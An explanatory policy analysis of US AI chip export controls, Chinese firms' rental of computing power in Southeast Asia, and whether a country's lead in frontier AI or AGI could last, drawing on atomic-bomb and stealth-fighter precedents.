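# How Rented Computing and Shell Companies Spread Frontier AI, and Whether a National Lead Can Last

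## How frontier AI is made and how chip exports are controlled

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. American companies make most of them, and Chinese companies are their closest competitors. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the computer chips that China can buy, in the hope of keeping its own companies ahead. The policy bears on whether the first country to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, could keep that capability to itself. Skeptics argue that rivals would reach similar capability within a few years by renting computing power abroad or working through firms in other countries. The strength of that argument depends partly on what is needed to make a frontier model and which parts of the process the law can control.

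### Training, weights and inference

A current AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. A developer starts with nearly random weights and has the model predict pieces of text, images or computer code from a vast collection. After each batch of predictions, software measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Training repeats this step an enormous number of times. Later stages reward the model for solving problems or following instructions, but they also work by adjusting weights.

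Running the finished model is called inference, and the weights stay fixed during it. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, 2025) divides inference into two steps that place different demands on a chip. During "prefill", the chip processes the whole query at once, which mostly requires fast arithmetic. During "decode", it produces the answer one small piece at a time and fetches data from memory for each piece, so the usual bottleneck is how quickly data moves on and off the chip.

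Training a frontier model is a large, concentrated expense, but the resulting weights are as easy to copy as any other file. Anyone who has them can run the model, even if they couldn't have trained it. Serving millions of users still takes a large number of chips, so a country could obtain an excellent model but be unable to use it widely.

Developers train on thousands of chips because training requires so much arithmetic. A run that keeps 100,000 chips busy for 100 days would take a single chip about 27,000 years. Every adjustment of the weights builds on the previous one, so the chips have to exchange results continually rather than only at the end, and a slow connection leaves expensive hardware idle. Developers therefore install the chips in data centers, buildings with the necessary power and cooling, and wire them together into a cluster. In its cost model of a training cluster, the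 Institute for Progress assigned 71% of the cost to servers, 19% to the network between them and 10% to energy. Inference can be spread across smaller sites because separate queries can be processed in separate places.

In June 2025 the Colossus cluster of Elon Musk's company xAI held 150,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 of the newer GB200s, by the Institute for Progress's count. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated that the computing power used for a frontier training run had grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that, if past growth continued, a leading system in 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts of power. Extrapolating past growth over five years gives a weak forecast, but the scale shows why a follower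 with a few thousand chips cannot simply repeat what the leader does.

### Who supplies the chips

Nvidia, a California company, designs the most widely used AI chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. Nvidia's H100 (2022) and H200 (2024) chips belong to the Hopper generation, which preceded Blackwell. The other large suppliers in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* are Google, Amazon and AMD, which are American, and Huawei, which is Chinese.

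Huawei has to rely on Chinese factories, chiefly those of the manufacturer SMIC. The United States and its allies restrict the sale of advanced chipmaking equipment to China, and McGuire reported that, as a result, SMIC had not advanced beyond a manufacturing process that Nvidia last used for a chip released in 2020. Even if Huawei made two million AI chips in 2026, which McGuire considered a very generous assumption, they would provide about 4% of the computing power that Nvidia produced that year. McGuire wants the controls kept, and the estimate is a year old, but later evidence also suggests a large gap. A November 2026 study listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips* found that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, described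 Chinese-made chips as having cornered the country's market. Domestic suppliers can dominate that market while falling far short of demand, because foreign rivals can barely enter it.

Epoch AI estimates from customs records and Chinese production data that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including Chinese-made chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* had earlier estimated the shares at 75% and 15%, but it counted known large systems rather than chips. Both estimates describe where the hardware is located, not who uses it.

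The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US government forbid the sale of a chip made in Taiwan. It gives the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, power over items "subject to U.S. jurisdiction". Under the foreign direct product rule, these include certain goods made abroad with American technology or software, or in a plant that depends on American equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory outside China needs at least one of these. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the version of the rule for advanced computing now applies to destinations worldwide.

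### Counting computing power

A count of chips is a poor measure of computing power when one chip model does several times the work of another. Two units account for this difference, and both are based on the number of operations a chip can perform per second.

US export rules use a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

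Researchers more often use the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates it by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The world total was more than 15 million H100-equivalents when Epoch AI launched its sales database. It has grown quickly since then, with shipments of Google's chips alone adding 2 million in the third quarter of 2026.

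Applied to the Institute for Progress's specifications, the two units give these results:

| Nvidia chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20, a reduced version for China | 296 | 2,368 | 0.15 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 1.0 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 1.0 |
| GB300, Blackwell generation | 5,000 | 60,000 | 2.5 |

The GB300 has 3.8 times the TPP of an H100 but equals only 2.5 H100-equivalents. The figures differ because TPP counts the GB300's ability to perform 15,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers. As of December 2025, the Institute for Progress knew of no frontier developer that had used this extra speed in training.

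Neither unit accounts for memory or networking. The H200 scores the same as the H100, but its memory moves data 40% faster, and Nvidia reports up to twice the inference performance. The H20 scores only 0.15 but is highly competitive for its price on some inference work. Nvidia's fastest links connect 72 Blackwell chips but only eight H200s. On one demanding inference task, Nvidia reported that H200 utilization fell by a factor of 3.5 when the job was spread from eight chips to 64 over a poor network.

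H100-equivalents also leave out differences in software. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 80% of the H100's TPP, but McGuire cites researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, who found that it performs only 60% as well. Together, the omissions can make a large difference. Li calculated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold while its 8-bit computing power rose 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents indicate reasonably well who could train a large model, but are less reliable for judging who could run one for many users.

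### What a license covers

Under this law, an export is a shipment out of the United States, and a reexport is a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another, such as from Malaysia to China. The law also covers transfers within a foreign country to a new user or a new use. BIS can require a license, which is permission for a particular transaction, for any of the three. It announces in advance whether it will review applications with a presumption of approval, case by case, or with a presumption of denial, which usually means refusal.

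China belongs to Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo. For these purposes China includes Hong Kong. Macau is not on the list, so the chip rules name it separately.

Since November 17, 2023, the license requirement has depended on ownership as well as location. BIS restated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that an exporter needs a license to send advanced chips to any company if it or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of the ownership chain) is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. An exporter therefore needs a license to send these chips to a Beijing company's subsidiary in Singapore.

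BIS had to clarify this because it had caused confusion in May 2025, when it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme only four months old. BIS had moved part of the headquarters requirement into that rule. As the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), exporters could not tell whether the older requirement had lapsed as well. A year later, BIS confirmed that it had not, but still allowed bona fide data center operators to keep using the chips they already had.

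### Controls on physical chips, 2022 to 2026

BIS issued the first broad controls on October 7, 2022, citing China's military modernization and surveillance and arguing that advanced AI models could help design weapons. According to McGuire, the rules barred China from buying any AI chip as capable as Nvidia's A100, released in 2020. But the restrictions depended on both a chip's computing speed and the speed of its links to other chips, so Nvidia could still sell China the A800 and H800, which had slower links.

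A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replaced the test with simpler thresholds that covered those versions. The same rule, in force from November 2023, introduced the headquarters requirement and extended licensing to more countries because chips could reach China through them. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had much less computing power but kept fast memory.

In 2025 the Trump administration restricted the H20 and then agreed to license it, but Chinese regulators banned its import. The Institute for Progress interpreted the ban as support for domestic chipmakers, while McGuire thought it was almost certainly a bargaining move to get a better chip. If so, it worked, because on December 8, 2025 the administration announced that it would allow exports of the H200, although President Trump refused to release the B30A, a Blackwell chip designed for China.

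The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) formally made the change on January 15, 2026. It moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200, with a TPP of 15,832, qualifies. Licenses carry heavy conditions. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker ships to American customers, and Chinese orders may not delay American ones. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples before the chips are exported. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely, and the applicant must list the remote users from China and seven other places. Routing the chips through the United States also let the government collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis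 News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

The easier treatment applied only to exports from the United States to users inside China or Macau. BIS kept its presumption of denial for reexports and for Chinese companies' operations in third countries, so on paper a Chinese company now had a better chance of obtaining H200s for use in Shanghai than in Malaysia.

McGuire had modeled the effect of three million H200s reaching China in 2026, which would have given it more computing power than it could otherwise make until 2028 at the earliest. Nothing of the sort happened. On July 14, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, as reported in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The obstacle was partly Beijing, which required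 import licenses of its own. In August, James reported the first deliveries under those licenses, to the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent. Each was understood to have a US-licensed allowance of up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. (That sits oddly with the January rule, although a presumption of denial is not a ban.)

Sales then picked up and stopped again within months. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in its third quarter, but on November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

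All of these controls apply to physical chips and their movement, but a Chinese developer that rents time on chips in a Malaysian data center receives no shipment. The headquarters requirement made exporters check who owned the buyer, which covered a Chinese subsidiary but not an independent Malaysian company with Chinese customers. The January 2026 list of remote users applied only to chips bound for China or Macau. McGuire wrote in December 2025 that US controls let Chinese companies rent American chips through the cloud but not own them, a reading that BIS has since partly disputed. In Congress, Representative Michael Lawler had complained that "physical export controls" did not apply to remote access, as Tang recounts in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). BIS did not issue a rule aimed directly at data centers in third countries that serve Chinese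 companies over a network until November 2026.

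## What it means to hold a lead, and the argument that no country can

A country has exclusivity when it alone has a given AI capability, and it has a lead when its AI is ahead of the next country's. Controls that leave remote access open may not protect either one. If Chinese developers used rented American chips to match the best American model of a year or two earlier, the United States would lose exclusivity over that model's capabilities but keep its lead. It would lose the lead too if they matched the current best model. People who argue about whether a country could "keep" AGI often misunderstand each other because one side means exclusivity and the other means the lead.

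### How exclusivity can end while a lead grows

Exclusivity refers to some threshold of capability. A country has reached the threshold if a developer under its jurisdiction holds the weights of a good enough model and can get enough chips to run it. A country whose people only use an American chatbot has not reached it, because the American company can cut them off. Rented chips are a borderline case because the owner can end the contract, but the developer keeps the weights it has trained.

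Suppose that an index measures AI capability and that AGI begins at 100. The leader reaches 100 at the start of 2030 and doubles its score every year. The follower reaches 100 at the start of 2032, so the lag, meaning the time between the leader's reaching a capability and the follower's reaching it, is two years. Exclusivity ends on that day whatever happens afterward, but by then the leader's score is 400. By the start of 2035 the leader is at 3,200, and the follower's position depends on how quickly it has improved since 2032:

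| Follower's doubling time | Follower's score in 2035 | Leader's score divided by follower's | Lag at the follower's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 400 | 8 | 3 years |
| 12 months | 800 | 4 | 2 years |
| 9 months | 1,600 | 2 | 1 year |

A follower that doubles every 18 months falls further behind even though it has AGI. One that doubles every 12 months stays two years behind, although the gap in points widens from 300 to 2,400. Only the follower that doubles every nine months catches up, in 2038, six years after exclusivity ended.

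Lag is also measured backward, as the time since the leader had the follower's current score. In 2035 the slowest of these followers has just reached the score the leader had three years before, but it will need another four and a half years to reach the leader's 2035 score.

Real AI capability has no such index, and it's unclear what a ratio of eight would mean in practice. If nearly everything useful became possible at 400, a leader at 3,200 would gain little from its huge lead. Still, a leader that stays ahead always has some capabilities the follower lacks. The claim that no country could keep AGI to itself is therefore about a fixed threshold, and it could be true even if the leader held a series of short monopolies on more advanced capabilities.

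So far the example has described a lead in time and capability, but a country can also lead in compute (how many chips it has) or in use (how widely it has put AI to work). *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the American research organization RAND, tracks capability, deployment and hardware as separate gaps between a leading and a following economy. One gap can close while another stays open. If a follower obtains the leader's best model, either by theft or because the developer publishes the weights, the capability gap falls to zero. But if the follower has a seventh of the chips, roughly China's position relative to the United States in Epoch AI's estimate of where chips are located, it can run only about a seventh as many copies. Its AI could then do much less work in total, though each answer would be nearly as good.

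### The argument in seven premises

The argument against a lasting monopoly runs from the chips to the limits of the leader's power. Spelled out, it has seven premises:

1. Developers can rent compute across borders. They need the use of chips rather than ownership of them, and can train a model in a foreign data center over a network.
2. Intermediaries can stand between the user and the chips. The supplier may see only a Malaysian cloud company or a newly formed subsidiary.
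3. Enough compute gets through to train a frontier model.
4. Know-how spreads too, through published research, people who change jobs, open-weight models (which anyone can download), theft, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.
5. Followers therefore catch up within a few years.
6. The leader cannot close the routes in time.
7. The leader cannot make its head start permanent.

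"Catch up" in premise 5 must mean reaching the capability the leader had when it first crossed the threshold. If it meant reaching the leader's current level, premise 5 would already contain the conclusion that the lead is lost.

Readers can also easily confuse evidence for one premise with evidence for another. A single lawful contract for a few hundred chips in Malaysia shows that cross-border renting works, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a follower can get enough computing power to train a frontier model. Having chips and know-how also doesn't determine when a follower will catch up. It might still need 15 years, and most people would call 15 years of sole possession a monopoly.

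If premises 1 to 6 are true, a second country reaches the threshold while the routes are still open, and exclusivity ends, as it does in 2032 in the example. Those premises don't determine whether the follower then doubles its score every nine months or every 18. The leader might use its two years alone to speed up its AI research with AGI, or to earn money for more data centers, and so pull away from a rival that also has AGI. Premise 7 rules this out, so the conclusion that the leader loses its lead depends on it. Even with premise 7, that conclusion is fairly weak, because a lead that isn't permanent could still last for decades.

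A leader might also use its head start to block the follower permanently, by sabotage or force. That would preserve exclusivity by closing the routes, so premise 6 would already be false.

The conclusion that no country can hold a lead could be true even if the argument for it failed. China might eventually make enough of its own chips, and then the premises about renting wouldn't matter. Someone might steal a trained model's weights, or a developer might publish them, and the follower would then need chips only to run the model. Refuting a premise therefore removes a reason to expect diffusion (the spread of a capability beyond the country that first had it), but it doesn't show that exclusivity would last.

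But an argument with seven premises deserves less confidence than any one of them. If the premises were independent and each had a 90% chance of being true, there would be a 53% chance that the first six were all true and a 48% chance that all seven were. They aren't independent, since a flow of chips large enough to satisfy premise 3 also makes premise 5 more likely, so the real figures would be somewhat higher. Still, someone who finds every premise plausible could reasonably be unsure of the conclusion.

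### Who expects AGI to spread

Sytsma describes two camps. The first draws on the economics of technological change and expects AGI to transform economies but eventually to diffuse, because rivals can invest, imitate and move resources. Its main uncertainty is how long that will take. The second thinks AGI, unlike earlier technologies, may let the leader entrench its position permanently. Sytsma associates this view with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 described a "decisive strategic advantage" large enough for world domination, and with Tom Davidson, who argued in 2025 that faster economic growth could by itself produce something close to strategic dominance. Sytsma cites Daniel Kokotajlo on both sides, as a source for the first camp's case and for his argument that a decisive advantage could emerge even from gradual progress.

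The disagreement is mostly about premise 7. Sytsma's own model can produce either convergence or lasting dominance, and both economies in it have AGI available as a form of labor. The follower can therefore lose permanently even if the leader never had a monopoly on AGI.

Security scholars have said less about how long a monopoly would last. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains five papers written for RAND and Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania. Two contributors, the political scientist James Fearon and RAND's Karl Mueller, discuss what would happen if one state got AGI first, but neither estimates how long it would be the only state with AGI. Fearon doubts that being first would let a state conquer a nuclear-armed rival, and he doesn't consider the exact date of AGI's arrival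 critical to that argument. He expects a delay between conceiving an AGI-enabled weapon and fielding it, because someone still has to build factories and train people, and he allows that a rival could use the delay to adapt.

Mueller considers what leaders would do if they feared a monopoly. A state losing the race might attack to prevent one, and a state that already had AGI might attack to preserve its advantage. But Mueller also thinks China might decide to be a "fast follower", letting the Americans reach AGI first because it expects to make better use of the technology. He assumes that major economies and militaries would need more than a few years to integrate AGI widely. If that assumption and premise 5 are both right, another country could have AGI before the leader had finished putting its own to use.

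Other contributors do take a position on timing. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe start from the assumption, citing the progress of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, that there will be no substantial gap between when major powers reach important AI milestones. Miles Brundage thinks other states will by default be not far behind, largely because the leading companies cannot yet stop sophisticated government hackers from stealing their work. He thinks those states would be limited mainly by the computing power they had for adapting and running what they stole. In effect, he predicts that the leading country will lose exclusive possession of frontier AI but keep a lead in computing power.

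*The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), an analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, reports that open models have repeatedly closed the gap with the frontier within months, yet it describes the contest between the United States and China as "first-past-the-post". The two claims are consistent only if being ahead at the frontier is worth a great deal even when others soon get what the leader has today. That may be so, but quick copying is not evidence that a lead is valuable.

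### The atomic monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on July 16, 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on August 29, 1949. The American monopoly had lasted a little over four years. In July 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency still considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

Espionage accounts for part of the difference. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bomb, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium design in June 1945. The first Soviet device followed it closely. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviet program a year or two, which would imply a monopoly of five or six years without it.

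But the Soviet Union had the design for four years before it had a bomb. It was short of uranium, and it had to build a reactor to make plutonium and a plant to separate the plutonium from the spent fuel. Its first production reactor did not start until June 1948. Britain also had the know-how well before it had the material. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and brought home much of what they learned, but Britain did not test a bomb until October 1952.

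The lead outlasted the monopoly by decades. The American stockpile grew from roughly 200 warheads in 1949 to more than 18,000 in 1960, when the Soviet Union had about 1,600, and the Soviet arsenal did not become the larger one until the late 1970s. Measured as a ratio, the American lead fell from about 60 to 1 in 1950 to about 12 to 1 in 1960, but measured in warheads it grew from roughly 300 to 17,000. (How much the extra warheads were worth is a separate question. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that thousands of them have not made it any safer for the United States to invade North Korea.)

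The important difference for the seven premises is that the Soviet Union could not rent a plutonium reactor. It had to find the uranium and build the entire production chain itself, which took four years with the resources of a large state and a stolen design. A follower that could rent the equivalent of the reactor would presumably need less time.

### Battleships, jet engines and stealth aircraft

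Other military technologies have spread much more slowly. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that weapons have become so complex that copying them no longer saves much time or money. According to the paper, imitation is a shortcut only under two conditions. First, the imitator must have, or be able to acquire easily, the necessary laboratories, test sites, skilled workers and accumulated knowledge, which the paper calls absorptive capacity. Second, the imitator must be able to obtain the innovator's know-how. Much of the know-how behind modern weapons is tacit, meaning that people acquire it through experience and cannot fully write it down. It is also spread across organizations so large that no single defector could take it all with them. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35 fighter, for example.

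The first of the two cases is HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that Britain commissioned in 1906 and that made every earlier one obsolete. Germany had only slightly more than a decade of experience building warships, and its navy had ignored early intelligence about the new design, but it produced comparable ships within three to five years. German industry could apply what it already knew about steel and chemicals to armor and shells. When the fleets met at Jutland in 1916, 2.45% of British shots and 2.3% of German shots hit.

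China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter went differently, even though China had far more help. Chinese hackers took some 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including stealth aircraft designs, and China obtained a stealth F-117 that had crashed in Serbia in 1999. It also spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015. China began its program in the late 1990s, and the resulting J-20 entered service in 2017, 12 years after the F-22. Gilli and Gilli judged the J-20 still inferior because its engines were old and underpowered and features at its sides and rear made it easier to detect. One of the engines intended for it had exploded in a ground test in 2015.

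Many analysts thought the J-20 ended American exclusivity in stealth fighters, and it did if having one in service is enough. But if the fighter must be as good as the F-22, the J-20 had not ended that exclusivity by early 2019, when Gilli and Gilli's article appeared. Their evidence stops there, so it can't show how far behind Chinese engines are now.

Their best evidence that tacit knowledge matters comes from the United States. From the 1990s, the US Navy repeatedly failed to reproduce Fogbank, a material it needed to refurbish nuclear warheads and which American workers had made in the 1980s. Few records of the process existed, and almost everyone who understood it had retired or left. Recovering it took ten years and more than $90 million, even though the United States was copying its own product and had no need for espionage.

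Robert Farley, a specialist in military technology, found the argument strong for very advanced systems in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), but objected that it leaves out the arms trade. Three of the four J-20s that performed at an air show in November 2018 flew with Russian engines, because China couldn't yet build an engine it trusted. Buying engines gave China a flying aircraft sooner, but not the best engine or independence from the supplier. The objection matters for AI because a Chinese developer without good enough chips can similarly rent Nvidia's.

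### Which precedent fits AI

AI doesn't match either precedent as a whole, because some of its parts are much harder to copy than others. Model weights are easier to copy than anything in the bomb or fighter programs. A country that steals them has the model itself, without the manufacturing it would still have to do after stealing the F-22's blueprints. Jordan Schneider, the host of the ChinaTalk podcast, was describing this difference when he contrasted the roughly three years that the Soviet Union needed to follow the American hydrogen bomb with about three months for an AI model that a rival can distill.

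Chip manufacturing is much closer to the jet engine. It depends on extreme precision, specialized machines and experience that a buyer cannot gain by taking a chip apart, and China's SMIC remains years behind. The ability to train a new frontier model is probably harder to copy than weights but easier to copy than chip manufacturing, since researchers publish much of the know-how and learn the rest by running expensive experiments.

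Under premises 1 to 3, a follower can skip making chips, the part of the problem that resembles building a jet engine. If it can rent enough of them, it lacks only know-how, and the leader's monopoly would probably last less than the four years of the atomic monopoly. If the leader closes the routes, the follower has to make its own chips, and China's record with fighter jets becomes the better guide. The precedents therefore can't settle how long an AGI monopoly would last until it is clear how much compute the follower can get.

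### Acquiring a technology and adopting it

Both precedents are weapons, which Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon, considers the wrong kind of comparison. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), he argues that AI has more in common with electricity or the combustion engine. Such a technology affects national power through its many applications and the economic growth it brings, so a country that has it must still put it to use.

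Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that to adopt a military innovation, a state needs both the money to buy or build it and an organization that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. After the Second World War, for example, aircraft carriers spread more readily than the practice of carrier warfare, which demanded a great deal of both money and organizational change.

Horowitz applied the point to AGI in *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, a conversation with Schneider. He worried that American companies would lead the world in breakthroughs while the US government adopted them slowly because of its bureaucracy, its budgeting and relations between the president and Congress. China might "get there later, but adopt the upside faster". The United States would then have had exclusivity for a time and would still lead in capability, but China would lead in use.

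This makes it less certain that a technical lead brings national power, but it doesn't favor any one country. A follower with a slow bureaucracy would also waste what it obtained. Private companies complicate the argument, since they can adopt AI without waiting for a ministry or an army, and much of the economic benefit would come through them.

Horowitz also doubts that AGI will arrive at a single recognizable moment, because people tend to stop calling something AI once computers can do it. If he is right, the leader might lose sole possession of AGI before anyone agreed that AGI existed. Use would be easier to observe than possession, and use depends heavily on compute. A follower that rents enough chips to train a model may have to rent many more to use it.

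## Renting computing power across borders

Under premise 1, a developer can train a model on chips that belong to someone else in another country. This is technically routine, and for American chips it was mostly lawful until November 2026. Chinese companies have rented such chips in Southeast Asia since at least February 2025. It's less clear how well renting substitutes for owning, because a renter depends on the chips' owner and on any government that can give the owner orders.

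### A training run from a distance

A developer starts by reserving a cluster rather than renting spare chips by the hour, because the whole cluster has to be free at the same time. According to *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2025), contracts with a neocloud (a company that mainly rents out AI chips) usually run two to three years, with five at the upper end. Some owners build clusters to order. The Japanese company Datasection charged one customer $74 million, on top of the rent, to set up a cluster in Sydney for that customer's exclusive use (*Notice Regarding Large-Scale Order*, 2025).

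The developer then sends its training data. Suppose the data contains 20 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads, at about four bytes each. That is 80 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in about 18 hours. Video takes up far more space, but a developer can load it onto hard drives and fly them over.

Engineers in China log in through an encrypted connection, install their own software and start the run. From then on, nearly all the traffic stays inside the data center. The engineers receive little more than error readings and warnings about failed machines, and on-site staff make the repairs. The program periodically saves a checkpoint, a set of files that lets the run resume after a failure.

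When the run ends, the developer downloads the weights. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which can be sent over the same connection in 27 minutes or carried on a portable drive. The chips that trained it may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A company can therefore train a model in one country and run it in another. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips* reports that the two companies train in Southeast Asia, while Chinese companies increasingly serve users at home with chips from Huawei and other local suppliers.

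### Latency and data-export law

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts a large amount of rented computing power abroad, but says Chinese developers probably can't use it for large-scale training because of latency, the time a signal takes to travel from one place to another. A reader commented on the article that the distance between China and a foreign data center is no barrier to training, and that restrictions on sending Chinese user data abroad are probably the bigger problem.

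Delay matters a great deal between chips working on the same training run, which exchange results within millionths of a second, but those chips are all in one place. A signal from Beijing to Johor, about 4,500 kilometers away, takes at least 22 thousandths of a second through optical fiber. Only instructions, data and saved files have to make that trip, and none of them is urgent. Even if the developer streamed all 80 terabytes of its data during a 100-day run, it would need about 75 megabits per second, which many homes have. American developers also work at a distance. OpenAI, based in San Francisco, rents a huge site in Abilene, Texas, from Oracle.

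ChinaTalk's objection would make more sense for a single run split between, say, Johor and Sydney. The two sites would have to combine their results every time they adjusted the weights, which might be every few seconds. For the trillion-weight model, each exchange could involve two terabytes of data, which would take 27 minutes on the connection above and 16 seconds on a line 100 times as fast. The line's capacity is the main constraint, although delay adds to the problem. A single large site abroad doesn't have this problem. Researchers have found ways for separate sites to exchange results less often, but training at one site remains simpler. So a developer can't treat chips in several countries as one cluster, and a national total of rented chips overstates the largest run those chips could support.

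Data-export law hinders only part of the work of training a model abroad. According to Tom's Hardware, private data cannot leave China, so developers have to do any training on Chinese users' data at home, even if they trained the base model abroad. China's Personal Information Protection Law is somewhat looser and permits transfers under conditions such as a government security review. A base model learns mostly from public web pages, books and code, and later training in mathematics or programming doesn't require personal data either. A developer can bring the base model home and finish training it there, which takes fewer chips.

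The law probably causes more trouble for inference than for training, because Chinese users' questions would have to be sent to Malaysia and the answers sent back. Beijing wrote the law and could relax it if it became a serious handicap.

### Why renting was lawful

In October 2008, before the deep-learning boom, a company asked BIS whether selling computing capacity over the internet counted as an export. BIS (2009) replied that it did not, because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider therefore didn't have to ask about a customer's nationality.

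Under the same opinion, if a foreign customer downloads data that it produced on the provider's machines, the provider is not the exporter, because the customer receives the main benefit. By that reasoning, a company that rents out a cluster doesn't export the model that a foreign tenant trains on it and downloads.

Under BIS's exceptions, a provider could still need a license to send a customer controlled software or unpublished technical instructions. Americans also needed one if they knew their service would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. Being aware that such use was highly probable counted as knowing. Training a general-purpose chatbot would not normally have required a license under these exceptions.

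BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to customers who use software on a provider's server without downloading it. It found no export of software, even when the customer was a foreign government. Both opinions addressed particular facts, and Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) cautions that BIS never intended its cloud opinions to be comprehensive rules. But they were still the agency's position when it began restricting AI chips in 2022.

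The Tom's Hardware article *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* notes that exports of Nvidia's AI chips to Malaysia typically needed no license. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's headquarters requirement, ByteDance would still have needed a license for a data center of its own, but it could rent the same chips from a cloud company based outside China.

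The law firm Wiley Rein confirms in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that US export controls did not bar remote access to computing power before BIS's rule of November 16, 2026, which restricts remote access to large amounts of it.

When Nvidia sells chips to a company operating a data center in Virginia, the sale isn't an export, even if the buyer is a foreign company's subsidiary. BIS therefore has no export license to which it could attach conditions about remote users. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, thinks Chinese companies probably rent in the United States but prefer other countries, because Washington can more easily gather intelligence within its own borders. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues believed in 2025 that ByteDance had a few sizable deals in the United States, notably in Northern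 Virginia.

### The main rentals

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is the largest known tenant. In June 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues described it as Oracle's largest customer for AI chips. They credited the partnership with making Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, part of the world's second-largest AI data center hub, and expected the companies' largest shared cluster to reach 600 to 700 megawatts within a year.

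Construction on roughly that scale followed. According to Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026), which relies partly on satellite images, one campus in Johor grew from 34,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 584,000 in October 2026, with 473 megawatts of power. The campus's October 2026 computing power is about twice that of xAI's Colossus in June 2025.

There is much less evidence about who uses the campus. Epoch AI lists the owner of the chips as unknown. DayOne runs the buildings, and its largest customer in 2025 was ByteDance, followed by Oracle. ByteDance needed a license to receive such chips itself, so Oracle or another non-Chinese company presumably owns most of them.

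Ownership is clearer on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam. Bloomberg's *Oracle Said to Advance Indonesia Cloud Services Plan* (2025) reported that Oracle would be the sole tenant of a group of DayOne data centers there. Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* (2026) puts the site's capacity at about 84,000 H100-equivalents. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that most of Oracle's AI chips in Southeast Asia were "widely believed" to serve ByteDance. That may well be true, but industry belief is much weaker evidence than a contract would be.

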